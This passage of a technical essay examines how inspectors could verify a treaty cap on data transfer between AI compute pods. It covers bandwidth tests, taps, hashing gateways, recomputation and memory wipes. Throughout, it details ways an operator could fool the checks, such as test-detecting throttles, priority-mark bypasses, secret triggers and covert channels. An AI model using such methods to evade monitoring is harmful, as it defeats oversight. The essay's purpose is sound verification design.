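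Military sites would cause the hardest disputes. An operator might have a genuine reason to refuse access to one, but an operator hiding a violation could give the same reason. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, which they think is feasible within one to two years. A country that already runs AI chips at such sites would have to move the chips or negotiate special arrangements.

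### Inspections without an accusation

Besides random routine visits, the parties need a way to order an extra inspection when something looks wrong. Some treaties let one state demand a challenge inspection of another. The demand amounts to a public accusation, which a government may hesitate to make against a powerful rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observe that states have not used this right when the violator had a great power as its patron. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspected violator could itself be a great power.

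Under one proposal, unusual measurements would trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. For an interconnect limit, the triggers might include a broken seal, an unexplained delivery of switches or a limiter that loses its connection. The agreement would state how soon inspectors must be allowed in.

Setting the triggers would be difficult. Cables at the example site might fail every day, and inspecting after every failure would overwhelm the inspectors and annoy the operator. If the trigger were ten unexplained failures in a week, an operator could alter nine cables a week and join 20 racks in three weeks. Random visits would still be necessary, and the inspectors could keep some of the thresholds secret. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to future work.

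They also recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a second layer. For a topology limit, a thorough inspection has to come first, because monitors on declared cables cannot detect traffic on undeclared ones.

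## What can a bandwidth test prove?

A bandwidth test can prove that an operator is breaking an interconnect limit, but a low reading does not prove compliance. If inspectors push 50 Gb/s through a link with a 1 Gb/s cap, the cap has failed. If they measure 0.9 Gb/s, they know only that the link can carry at least that much, and its true maximum might be 1 Gb/s or 400 Gb/s. The test gives a lower bound on the link's capacity, but verifying compliance requires an upper bound. Network engineers rarely worry about the difference because they have no reason to make their own network look slow, but an operator hiding a fast link does have a reason.

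A network device could slow down whenever it detects a bandwidth test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during official tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with software that detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched on the full pollution controls during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the excess by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

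### Tests that engineers already use

A point-to-point test sends data from one machine to another as fast as possible. One common tool, ib_write_bw, writes from the memory of one machine directly into the memory of the other. Cisco ran it between two servers over a 400 Gb/s link and reached about 391 Gb/s with large messages. Packet headers accounted for the rest. Smaller messages gave much lower results on the same link:

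| Message size | Average rate |
|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 0.1 Gb/s |
| 16 bytes | 0.8 Gb/s |
| 1,024 bytes | 49 Gb/s |
| 8,192 bytes | 54 Gb/s |
| 1 MB | 392 Gb/s |

The link carried about six million of the smallest messages per second regardless of their size, so most of its capacity went unused. An operator could therefore get a reading below 1 Gb/s from a 400 Gb/s link by running the test with 16-byte messages, without altering any equipment. The averages could also be low for less obvious reasons. With 8,192-byte messages, the link averaged 54 Gb/s but peaked at 381 Gb/s. Inspectors should test many message sizes and record the peaks.

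A collective test makes a whole group of chips exchange data at once. NVIDIA's nccl-tests suite times operations such as the all-reduce, which training uses to average gradients. AMD's *RCCL Benchmarking* describes a similar set of tests for AMD chips, and AWS provides one for Amazon's Trainium.

These programs report two speeds. Algorithm bandwidth is the amount of data divided by the time taken. Bus bandwidth adjusts that figure for the traffic each chip has to send. If n chips pass data round a ring, each sends (n − 1)/n of the data while the group adds up its values, and the same amount again while the group shares the total:

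bus bandwidth = (data ÷ time) × 2(n − 1)/n

With eight chips, bus bandwidth is 1.75 times algorithm bandwidth. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* points out that the program measures only algorithm bandwidth and calculates bus bandwidth from it. Bus bandwidth is useful for judging how fully a job uses the hardware. To check a cap, inspectors should also count the bytes that cross the pod's boundary, because the formula gives the wrong result if, for example, the switches do some of the adding.

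Software can lower the result of a collective test even if nobody is cheating. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, chooses a method for each operation by predicting which will be fastest. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with measured times in 154 cases. In 19 of them, the chosen method was more than 10 per cent slower than the best one, and in the worst cases it took about twice as long. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) describes small machines on which NCCL fell back to ordinary TCP connections because the default set-up had not configured the fast network.

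Engineers can often find such problems by testing in layers. NVIDIA's *Performance and tuning* advises that if the point-to-point tests reach the expected speed but NCCL does not, NCCL's settings may be at fault. Inspectors could use the same comparison to catch an operator who had slowed only the collective test.

Existing pass marks for bandwidth tests don't help verify a bandwidth cap. NVIDIA's *Run NCCL Benchmarks* describes an automatic check that treats any result below a threshold as a sign of a network problem, such as a degraded link or a faulty adapter. That check tests for a minimum speed, but verifying a cap requires testing against a maximum.

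### Testing many pods together

A test of one link can miss a violation that is spread over many links. A GB200 rack has 36 frontend ports. If each carried no more than 1 Gb/s, a test of any single port would find nothing wrong, but together they could carry 36 Gb/s (4.5 GB/s), which is 36 times the cap Lucid Computing proposes for the whole rack. A collective test can load all the ports at once, along with the switches between pods.

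A collective test is also very close to the activity that the agreement forbids. In a ring all-reduce of 50 GB across 100 pods, each pod sends about 99 GB. That takes about 13 minutes at 125 MB/s, but could take two seconds with one unrestricted 400 Gb/s port per pod. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared nccl-tests with the training of a 340-billion-weight model on 2,048 H100s. For the two most common kinds of exchange, average bandwidth in the tests was within 4 to 8 per cent of that in training. If a collective test runs fast between pods, training almost certainly could too.

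Their records also suggest which operations to test. Nearly all the traffic came from reduce-scatter, in which the chips add up their data and each keeps part of the total, and all-gather, in which each chip shares its part with the others. Together these do the same job as an all-reduce, but all-reduce itself accounted for less than 0.4 per cent of the traffic. An operator could therefore slow all-reduce without much affecting this kind of training. The main transfers between servers were 13 to 27 MB each, and inspectors should include transfers of those sizes in the test.

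A collective test is weak because it runs only as fast as its slowest member. When Jia and colleagues trained a small model on a group of servers that included a known slow one, some operations ran at about 10 GB/s instead of 170. If an operator had bypassed the limiters on 20 of the 555 racks in the example site, an all-reduce across the whole site would still have to wait for the other 535, and the result would look compliant.

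Testing smaller groups helps only if every rack in the group has a bypass. NVIDIA provides a script that repeats the tests with fewer and fewer machines, but only about one in 800 random pairs of racks would consist of two altered racks. Inspectors would need to test about 2,400 pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding such a pair.

Testing each rack against a fast machine supplied by the inspectors is far more efficient than testing racks together, because one altered rack is then enough to produce a high reading. Testing 76 random racks this way would give the same 95 per cent chance of detection, provided the test used the bypass. Inspectors could save the collective test for racks that already look suspicious. Although a fast result in that test would be strong evidence of a violation, a slow result from a large group is very weak evidence of compliance.

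### When a low reading supports an upper limit

A low reading is more informative if inspectors control the traffic at both ends, because the operator's own machines could send it slowly. Keysight's *Validating AI Fabric Without GPUs* describes commercial equipment that imitates the network traffic of an all-reduce. By the company's own figures, the equipment's results were within 1 per cent of those from real GPUs at most message sizes. Inspectors could attach one of these machines on the pod's side of the limiter and another outside.

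This would test the limiter and the cables but not the pod's own adapters. Keysight says its equipment does not imitate congestion inside the servers. Inspectors would therefore also need to run some tests from the pod's own machines, using software that both sides had checked.

Inspectors should also confirm that their equipment can detect a fast link. With the operator's agreement, they could briefly bypass the limiter and check that the reading rises to nearly 400 Gb/s. If it falls to 1 Gb/s when they put the limiter back, they know that the limiter is causing the low reading, not some setting in the test. The physical speed switch that Scher and Thiergart suggest would make this easy, because inspectors could run the same test with the switch in each position.

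The test also has to last long enough to average out bursts. Lucid Computing's 60-second average permits a 7.5 GB burst, so a compliant link could average 61 Gb/s in a one-second test. Over ten minutes, the same burst would raise the average only to 1.1 Gb/s.

Since the agreement caps a pod's total traffic, inspectors need to load every path at once, including the storage and management networks. A GB200 rack's management ports could together carry 18 times the cap, though they are easy to overlook because they are slow by data-centre standards. The management switch in Cisco's design supports up to 10 Gb/s on each of its 48 ordinary ports.

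Inspectors could also unplug the declared link and try to reach the pod. Any reply would reveal another path, though an operator could keep a hidden path silent during the test.

Random timing helps against some kinds of cheating. If an operator bypasses the limiter for eight hours every night, eight tests at random times have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one during those hours. This figure assumes the operator cannot restore the limit before the test begins, which takes minutes if a cable has to be moved back but only seconds if a script can restore a software setting.

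No series of tests can rule out a secret trigger. A limiter might let traffic through at full speed only after it receives a particular 64-bit number. Inspectors who tried a million numbers a second would need up to 585,000 years to try them all. To rule out such a trigger, they have to examine the device or find a physical limit on its speed.

A link's maximum physical bandwidth is its number of lanes multiplied by the fastest rate each lane can carry. For example, NVIDIA lists its BlueField-4 card at 800 Gb/s per port with 200 Gb/s lanes, which implies four lanes. Firmware cannot make a port run faster than its circuits allow, so this figure, unlike a test result, is an upper bound.

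Inspectors can measure the current signalling rate with their own instruments, even when a link is idle, because Ethernet links of these kinds send symbols continuously. A 1 Gb/s optical link sends 1.25 billion symbols a second. The type of 400 Gb/s module that Cisco used has four lanes, each sending about 53 billion symbols a second. If the pod's only cable carries the slower signal, it can carry no more than 1 Gb/s of data at that moment. If the device at one end has no circuits for anything faster, that limit will hold until someone replaces or bypasses the device.

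### A 400 Gb/s port with a declared limit of 1 Gb/s

Suppose a pod's only data cable leads to a 400 Gb/s switch port, and the operator declares that the port carries no more than 1 Gb/s. A ten-minute test measures 1 Gb/s. The inspectors now know that something slowed that traffic that day, but they still have to find out what slowed it.

If the switch is the one in Cisco's guide, its specifications already provide a clue. Its 400 Gb/s ports can also run at lower speeds, but the slowest listed is 10 Gb/s per lane. A reading of 1 Gb/s must therefore come from a software rule or from a slower device elsewhere on the path. Further tests could distinguish between them:

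| Finding | Likely explanation | Is the limit a removable lock? |
|---|---|---|
| The cable carries a 400 Gb/s signal | Software is holding packets back | Yes |
| Data moves at nearly 400 Gb/s for 0.15 seconds, then slows | A software rule allows a 7.5 GB burst | Yes |
| The port runs fast for a few seconds after a restart | The rule takes effect late | Yes |
| Packets with a different priority mark travel faster | The rule covers only some traffic | Yes, and the cap has already failed |
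| The cable carries a 1 Gb/s signal from a device with no faster circuits | The hardware sets the limit | No, but someone could bypass the device |

Inspectors should pay particular attention to priority marks, the numbers in packet headers that Cisco's configuration uses to sort packets into queues. Packets marked 26 join a queue for direct transfers between machines' memories, those marked 48 join a high-priority queue, and all others join a default queue. If an operator capped only the default queue, a test with unmarked packets would give a low reading while gradients marked 26 travelled at full speed. Inspectors could try all 64 possible marks in just over five minutes. Five seconds per mark would be enough, because an uncapped queue would use up the burst allowance in a fraction of a second.

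A removable lock is not in itself a violation, since the agreement may allow limits in software. But, as with a firmware lock, the inspectors should ask who can change the setting. If the operator can, the reading is weak evidence of what the bandwidth will be after the inspectors leave.

### Traffic counters

Switches and network adapters also count the bytes that pass through them. Reading these counters takes no serving time and adds no network traffic. After Cisco's bandwidth tests, its switch had counted 344 GB in the queue for direct memory transfers and only 258 kB in the default queue.

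A running total includes bursts that occasional speed readings can miss. A link limited to 125 MB/s can carry at most 324 TB in 30 days, so a larger increase in the total would prove a violation. But the operator could stay within that total and still break the limit by leaving the link idle for most of the month, then sending all 324 TB at 400 Gb/s in less than two hours. Inspectors would need totals for much shorter periods to detect this.

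The main weakness, as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-machine experiment, is that the operator's equipment reports the numbers.

An active test can check a counter's accuracy. If inspectors send exactly 1 TB through a port, the counter should rise by slightly more than that, because it also counts packet headers. A smaller rise would mean the counter leaves out some traffic. But the operator could still falsify the numbers after the inspectors leave.

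NVIDIA's NCCL Inspector logs the type, size and speed of each operation it samples, and how many chips and servers took part, so it records more than the volume of traffic. Jia and colleagues found that it slowed real training jobs by less than 2 per cent. In one of those jobs, groups of 1,024 GPUs on 256 servers exchanged data. A log entry showing a group that large would be very hard to explain in a cluster that is supposed to run only inference.

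An operator could avoid creating such entries by switching off logging or using a different communication library. The logs would therefore be more useful to a company that wants to support a voluntary promise than to an inspector who suspects a government of cheating.

### How often to test, and what it costs

Testing takes up little serving time. If each rack is unavailable for half an hour, testing 76 racks once a month uses 38 rack-hours, or about 0.01 per cent of the example site's monthly total. One team of inspectors could do the work in about a week.

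The loss could be much larger if a test needs the pod's memory and the operator has to unload the model. Reloading a model with 6 trillion weights at 125 MB/s takes 13 hours, which for 76 racks raises the loss to about 1,000 rack-hours, or 0.26 per cent. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by using their own traffic generators, or by running small tests that leave the weights in place.

It makes sense to repeat a test whenever someone has replaced a limiter, updated its firmware or broken a seal, and to test a random sample of the other racks at each visit. More frequent testing would help less than controlling the equipment, because an operator who can lift the cap with one command can also restore it when a test starts.

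Inspectors should first trace the cables, then examine the limiter, send test traffic through the same cables, and seal the equipment. The test can reveal a faulty limiter that looks exactly like a working one. It can also reveal mistakes in the inspection. If inspectors measured 5 Gb/s through a device that supposedly had only 1 Gb/s circuits, they would know that they had misidentified the device or missed another path.

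No one appears to have published a trial of bandwidth testing against an operator who is trying to deceive the inspectors. Lucid Computing has announced adversarial tests of its own design, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list basic attacks on their prototype as their second priority, after trials on more realistic hardware. In a useful trial, one team would hide fast paths or removable locks in some of a cluster's pods, and a second team would try to identify those pods without knowing how many there were. The share of altered pods that the second team missed would give the first real estimate of how far inspectors can trust a low reading.

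## How can the limit be watched between inspections?

Inspectors could watch the limit between visits by recording fingerprints of all the data that crosses each pod's boundary and later checking a random sample. They need continuous evidence because an operator can undo a topology limit within hours of one visit and restore it before the next. Seals and cameras might show that someone touched a cable, but not what data the pods exchanged.

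### Copying the traffic

A network tap copies the data on a link. The simplest kind is a passive splitter, in which two fused optical fibres share the light. It might send 5 per cent of the light to a recording device and let the rest continue. It has no electronics and adds no delay.

Many optical links have little light to spare for a splitter. Cankaya calculates that splitters should work on single-mode fibre, which data centres use for longer distances. On the cheaper multimode fibre common over short distances, the copied signal would probably be too weak to read, and the operator might have to replace the optical modules at both ends of those links.

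An active tap receives the signal, copies it and sends it on. It adds a delay and can cut off the pod if the tap fails, but it can also remove hidden messages from the traffic.

Copper links, such as NVLink inside a rack, are much harder to tap. A splitter cannot divide the electrical signal, so a device has to convert it into digital data, correct heavy distortion and transmit it again. Cankaya suggests that the manufacturer could add an output for copied data to its switch chips, or engineers could insert retimers, chips that clean up and repeat a signal. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their makers would also have to add an output. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

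An interconnect limit allows full speed inside a pod, so inspectors can check compliance without tapping the pod's copper links. Without those taps, they would have no direct record of training that stays within one rack.

### Where to put the taps

Cankaya's cost estimates depend on where the taps go:

| Place | What the taps record | Share of data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, answers and administration | Under 0.01% |
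| Storage network | Models and datasets that pods load or save | About 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Backend network, optical links | Gradients and other intermediate results | About 0.2 to 1.5% |

The first estimate uses xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs that cost about $9.3 billion. Cankaya estimates that, even with 100 times the expected serving traffic, the data centre would need only about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can configure) and 300 optical modules, which would cost $885,000 in total. The estimate covers materials but not guards or other physical security.

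The backend estimates assume that inspectors record only a sample of the traffic. Splitters would cover every link, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic could be enough to find a gradient, which would be hard to explain in a cluster that only runs inference.

Supplying those optical switches worldwide could be difficult. At one switch per 256 chips, the present stock of about 15 million H100 equivalents would need about 58,600 switches, and the 100 million chips forecast for 2027 would need about 390,600. Cankaya gives the larger figure for the present stock, but it matches the 2027 forecast. An agreement that removed backend networks would avoid most of the demand in either case.

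Taps on the outside links are cheap but cannot check an interconnect limit, because traffic between two pods in the same building never reaches those links. Inspectors would need a tap at each pod's boundary. For the example site's 555 racks, using Cankaya's prices for one FPGA and two optical modules per tap:

555 × ($5,000 + 2 × $450) ≈ $3.3 million

That is about 0.2 per cent of the cost of a site with 40,000 accelerators, if each costs as much as at Colossus.

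Taps could also give indirect evidence of a hidden cable. A pod that spends time training has less capacity for serving, so the taps should record fewer answers from it.

### Fingerprinting everything at the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a gateway for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The gateway could also sit at the boundary of a pod.

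The gateway first removes ways an operator could hide a message. For example, a computer opening a connection can choose a port number, so an operator can send one bit by choosing between two numbers. The gateway replaces such choices with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing conveys little.

It then computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. If the operator has changed even one character, the hash will not match.

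Nobody can reverse a hash, but an inspector could guess a short message, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could find any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing at least ten tokens together would prevent this.

Storage looks affordable. By one estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million of hard drives. Most of that data is formatting, because many services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of standard text. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, this text alone would bring a 72-GPU rack to 144 MB/s, above even Lucid Computing's cap, so an operator would have to add it on servers outside the pod. Under a 10 MB/s cap, all 555 racks together could send at most 175 petabytes a year.

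The only test of the gateway so far is a software simulation, which handled about 39 Mb/s. A single rack under a 10 MB/s cap could send 80 Mb/s, about twice that. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 Gb/s, and stock exchanges record traffic with FPGA taps. But nobody has built this gateway in hardware or let skilled attackers test it.

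### Recomputing a random sample

With only a cap, inspectors know how much data left a pod but not whether it was answers or compressed gradients. They could find out by recomputation. The inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator supplies the model and the matching requests and answers. A separate computer then runs the model on those requests and checks that it produces the same answers. A gradient would fail this check because serving the declared model would not produce it.

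As with cables, the sample can be small. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of outputs are false, however large the data centre is. If 20 of the 555 racks are sending gradients through their tapped links, and all racks send equal amounts of data, 82 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 20.

Honest answers can also fail to match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly and lead the model to pick a different token. An inspector who tolerates such differences leaves the operator room to hide data in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token. For a 72-GPU rack producing 2,000 tokens per second per GPU:

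72 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 14,400 bits/s, or 1.8 kB/s

A 27 GB compressed update for a trillion-weight model would take almost six months to send at that rate, compared with 46 minutes under a 10 MB/s cap. At 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, sending it would take about five weeks. Sampling leaves a similar gap, since 0.1 per cent of 10 MB/s is 10 kB/s. Even so, recomputation could slow covert training across pods far more than a cap that still allows normal serving.

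Exact recomputation would close most of the first gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common serving programs give repeatable results under the same conditions. The operator would have to record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for a model with 4 billion weights, but the software is not yet efficient.

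Recomputation does little to restrict incoming data, because a request can contain almost anything. It also wouldn't flag answers that hidden chips later use for reinforcement learning, because producing them is ordinary inference. But if the agreement listed the permitted weights, a check could reveal that the operator had replaced them with newly trained ones.

Training inside a single pod may produce no output to check, but inspectors could compare the pod's power use with the energy its declared work should need. Power readings alone are weak evidence, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). Rerunning the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the paper's worst-case bound on hidden computation by about 70 per cent. Adding assumptions about the kind of work the operator is hiding brings the reduction to 95 per cent.

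### The cost in secrecy and trusted equipment

The computer that checks the answers has to handle the operator's model and its users' text. The operator will not want to put these on the inspector's computer, and the inspector has no reason to trust results from the operator's.

Cankaya suggests at least three small, isolated clusters inside the operator's building, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data and release a result only if they agreed. They might fill only three racks, but they would need much stricter protection than the pods, because a leak of a few thousand bits, though too slow for training, could reveal a valuable secret.

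*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes three other arrangements. The operator could recompute the answers inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could do so inside one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs.

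Zero-knowledge proofs need no shared computer, but they are slow. One system described in Cankaya's working paper took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one GPU 28 days, or 28 GPUs one day. A large data centre could spare that many GPUs, though leading models are many times larger. The proofs hide the weights but usually reveal the model's general design, and they do not yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

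### Limiting each piece of work

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test in which the operator must divide its recorded traffic into separate pieces of work. Each piece must have a small input and a small output, and a computer must be able to reproduce the output from the input and a fixed set of files with a limited amount of computation. The inspector does not need to see the model or judge what its code does.

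Serving a model fits easily within these limits. An answer depends only on the fixed model and the conversation so far, and even a million-token conversation takes about 2 MB when stored as token IDs.

Each training step, however, depends on the weights and optimizer values left by the previous one. For a trillion-weight model, this training state is 8 to 16 TB, at least 4 million times as large as the conversation. If the operator counts it as an input, the piece exceeds the input limit. Otherwise, reproducing the step means repeating all earlier training, which exceeds the computation limit.

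Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their test while doing a frontier training run. The test is probably less effective at catching small changes to an existing model. Training a billion added weights requires about 16 GB of state, still 8,000 times the size of the long conversation, but training a million requires only 16 MB. Limits generous enough for video or large files might let 16 MB through.

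The inspector still needs to trust the record of traffic and the measurement of computation. But the recomputation could run on the operator's own equipment, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

### Wiping the pods' memory

Low-communication training works because each pod keeps its changed weights between exchanges. Inspectors could disrupt it by regularly requiring the operator to erase a pod's memory and reload only approved weights.

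Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how an operator could prove that it had wiped a machine's memory. The inspector sends the machine a short random number. The machine uses it to compute a long series of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, and writes them over its old data until the memory is full. The inspector then asks for the values at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

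A machine that had kept some old data would have to recompute the missing values, which should take too long. The processor in Amodo Design's test server could compute about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, so the engineers designed the series to require at least 65,536 hashes to recompute any requested value. This margin would disappear if the operator had a much faster computer nearby.

Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, and erased over 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. The company later took measurements on a server with H200 GPUs, and estimates from them that the method would take 43 minutes on a GB200 tray, excluding its disks.

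Writing to all 15 TB of the tray's disks could take more than 24 hours. In the test, a 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged only about 160 MB/s once its fast cache was full. Writing to several drives at once might cut the time, to about six hours if the tray had four equal drives. Keeping disks outside the pods would avoid the problem.

During a wipe, all the trays in a rack have to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move old data from one to another. If a whole rack could be filled in 43 minutes, a daily wipe would take up about 3 per cent of serving time. The operator would also need a fast, inward-only path for approved weights, because reloading a trillion-weight model under a 10 MB/s cap takes more than a day.

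Wipes and a cap work well together because of that same delay. To continue a covert run, the operator would have to copy the changed weights out before each wipe and back in afterwards. At one byte per weight, each transfer would take 28 hours, which is longer than the day between wipes. Restoring the full 16 TB training state would take more than 18 days. Small changes would be easier to preserve, since the 16 GB state for a billion added weights could be restored in 27 minutes.

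In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer calls memory wipes "maybe impractical" within a year, because they would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory. In a GB200 rack without disks, that means at most about 3 GB could stay unwiped. Amodo Design expects to get the unwiped part below 1 GB. If that figure is per tray, up to about 19 GB could stay unwiped across the rack's 18 trays, enough for the training state of a billion added weights. The wipe would also miss any hidden memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

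### Radio, power and timing signals

An operator might try to send data past the taps by radio or along the power lines. A hidden transmitter could be fast, so inspectors have to search for one and shield the pods. The unintended signals from ordinary computers are much weaker. According to Cankaya, radio waves from a computer's memory are among the fastest of these signals that researchers have demonstrated, and they carried about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres and 100 over 7 metres.

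Defenders can enclose the equipment, filter its power lines and cover the remaining signals with noise. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically keep these channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At 1 kb/s, a 27 GB update would take nearly seven years to send.

An operator could also send signals through the gateway itself by varying the order of packets or faking a chip failure partway through an answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose setting a fixed order and number of packets for each connection. They estimate that faked failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs if the operator kept to a normal failure rate.

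Cankaya estimates that a well-controlled boundary around a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would leak around 100 bits per second, but this is an informed guess that nobody has checked by measuring traffic at a real site. If recomputation were inexact, the choice of tokens in answers could carry about 40 million bits per second out of the same cluster. Making recomputation exact would therefore reduce leakage far more than further shielding would.

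### Trusting the monitoring devices

The operator may fear that the inspector's tap will leak secrets or alter traffic, and the inspector may fear that the operator has tampered with it to make it report false hashes. Examining the tap's chips would not rule out either problem, because researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Cankaya notes that after three decades of trying, nuclear arms-control researchers have not produced a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very simple chip.

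Cankaya's approach avoids needing a chip that both sides trust. A tap does little more than find packet contents and compute hashes, so a small circuit without software is enough. Putting this circuit on an FPGA also makes sabotage harder, because the manufacturer does not know in advance what circuit the buyer will load. The optical splitters contain only glass, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

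Each side can also supply its own device. A splitter sends both devices the same traffic, and the two sides compare the results. They would choose the gateway's random numbers jointly, as they would when selecting racks to inspect. Each side would commit to its number before learning the other's.

The operator can use another splitter, on the tap's outgoing line, to get a copy of everything the inspector's tap sends. The operator then recomputes the hashes to check that the tap is sending nothing else. To stop the tap from leaking secrets through the timing of its signals, the operator's equipment can forward the hashes on a fixed schedule. The inspector receives a copy of the forwarded signal and checks that the operator has not changed it.

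These checks depend on the two sides' devices not sharing a weakness, so the devices should come from different suppliers. Faults are also a problem because a device could be rigged to give a wrong result, and the disagreement would convey one bit to the inspector. The parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. They would also need a secure way to get an alarm out of the building when the devices disagree, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem.
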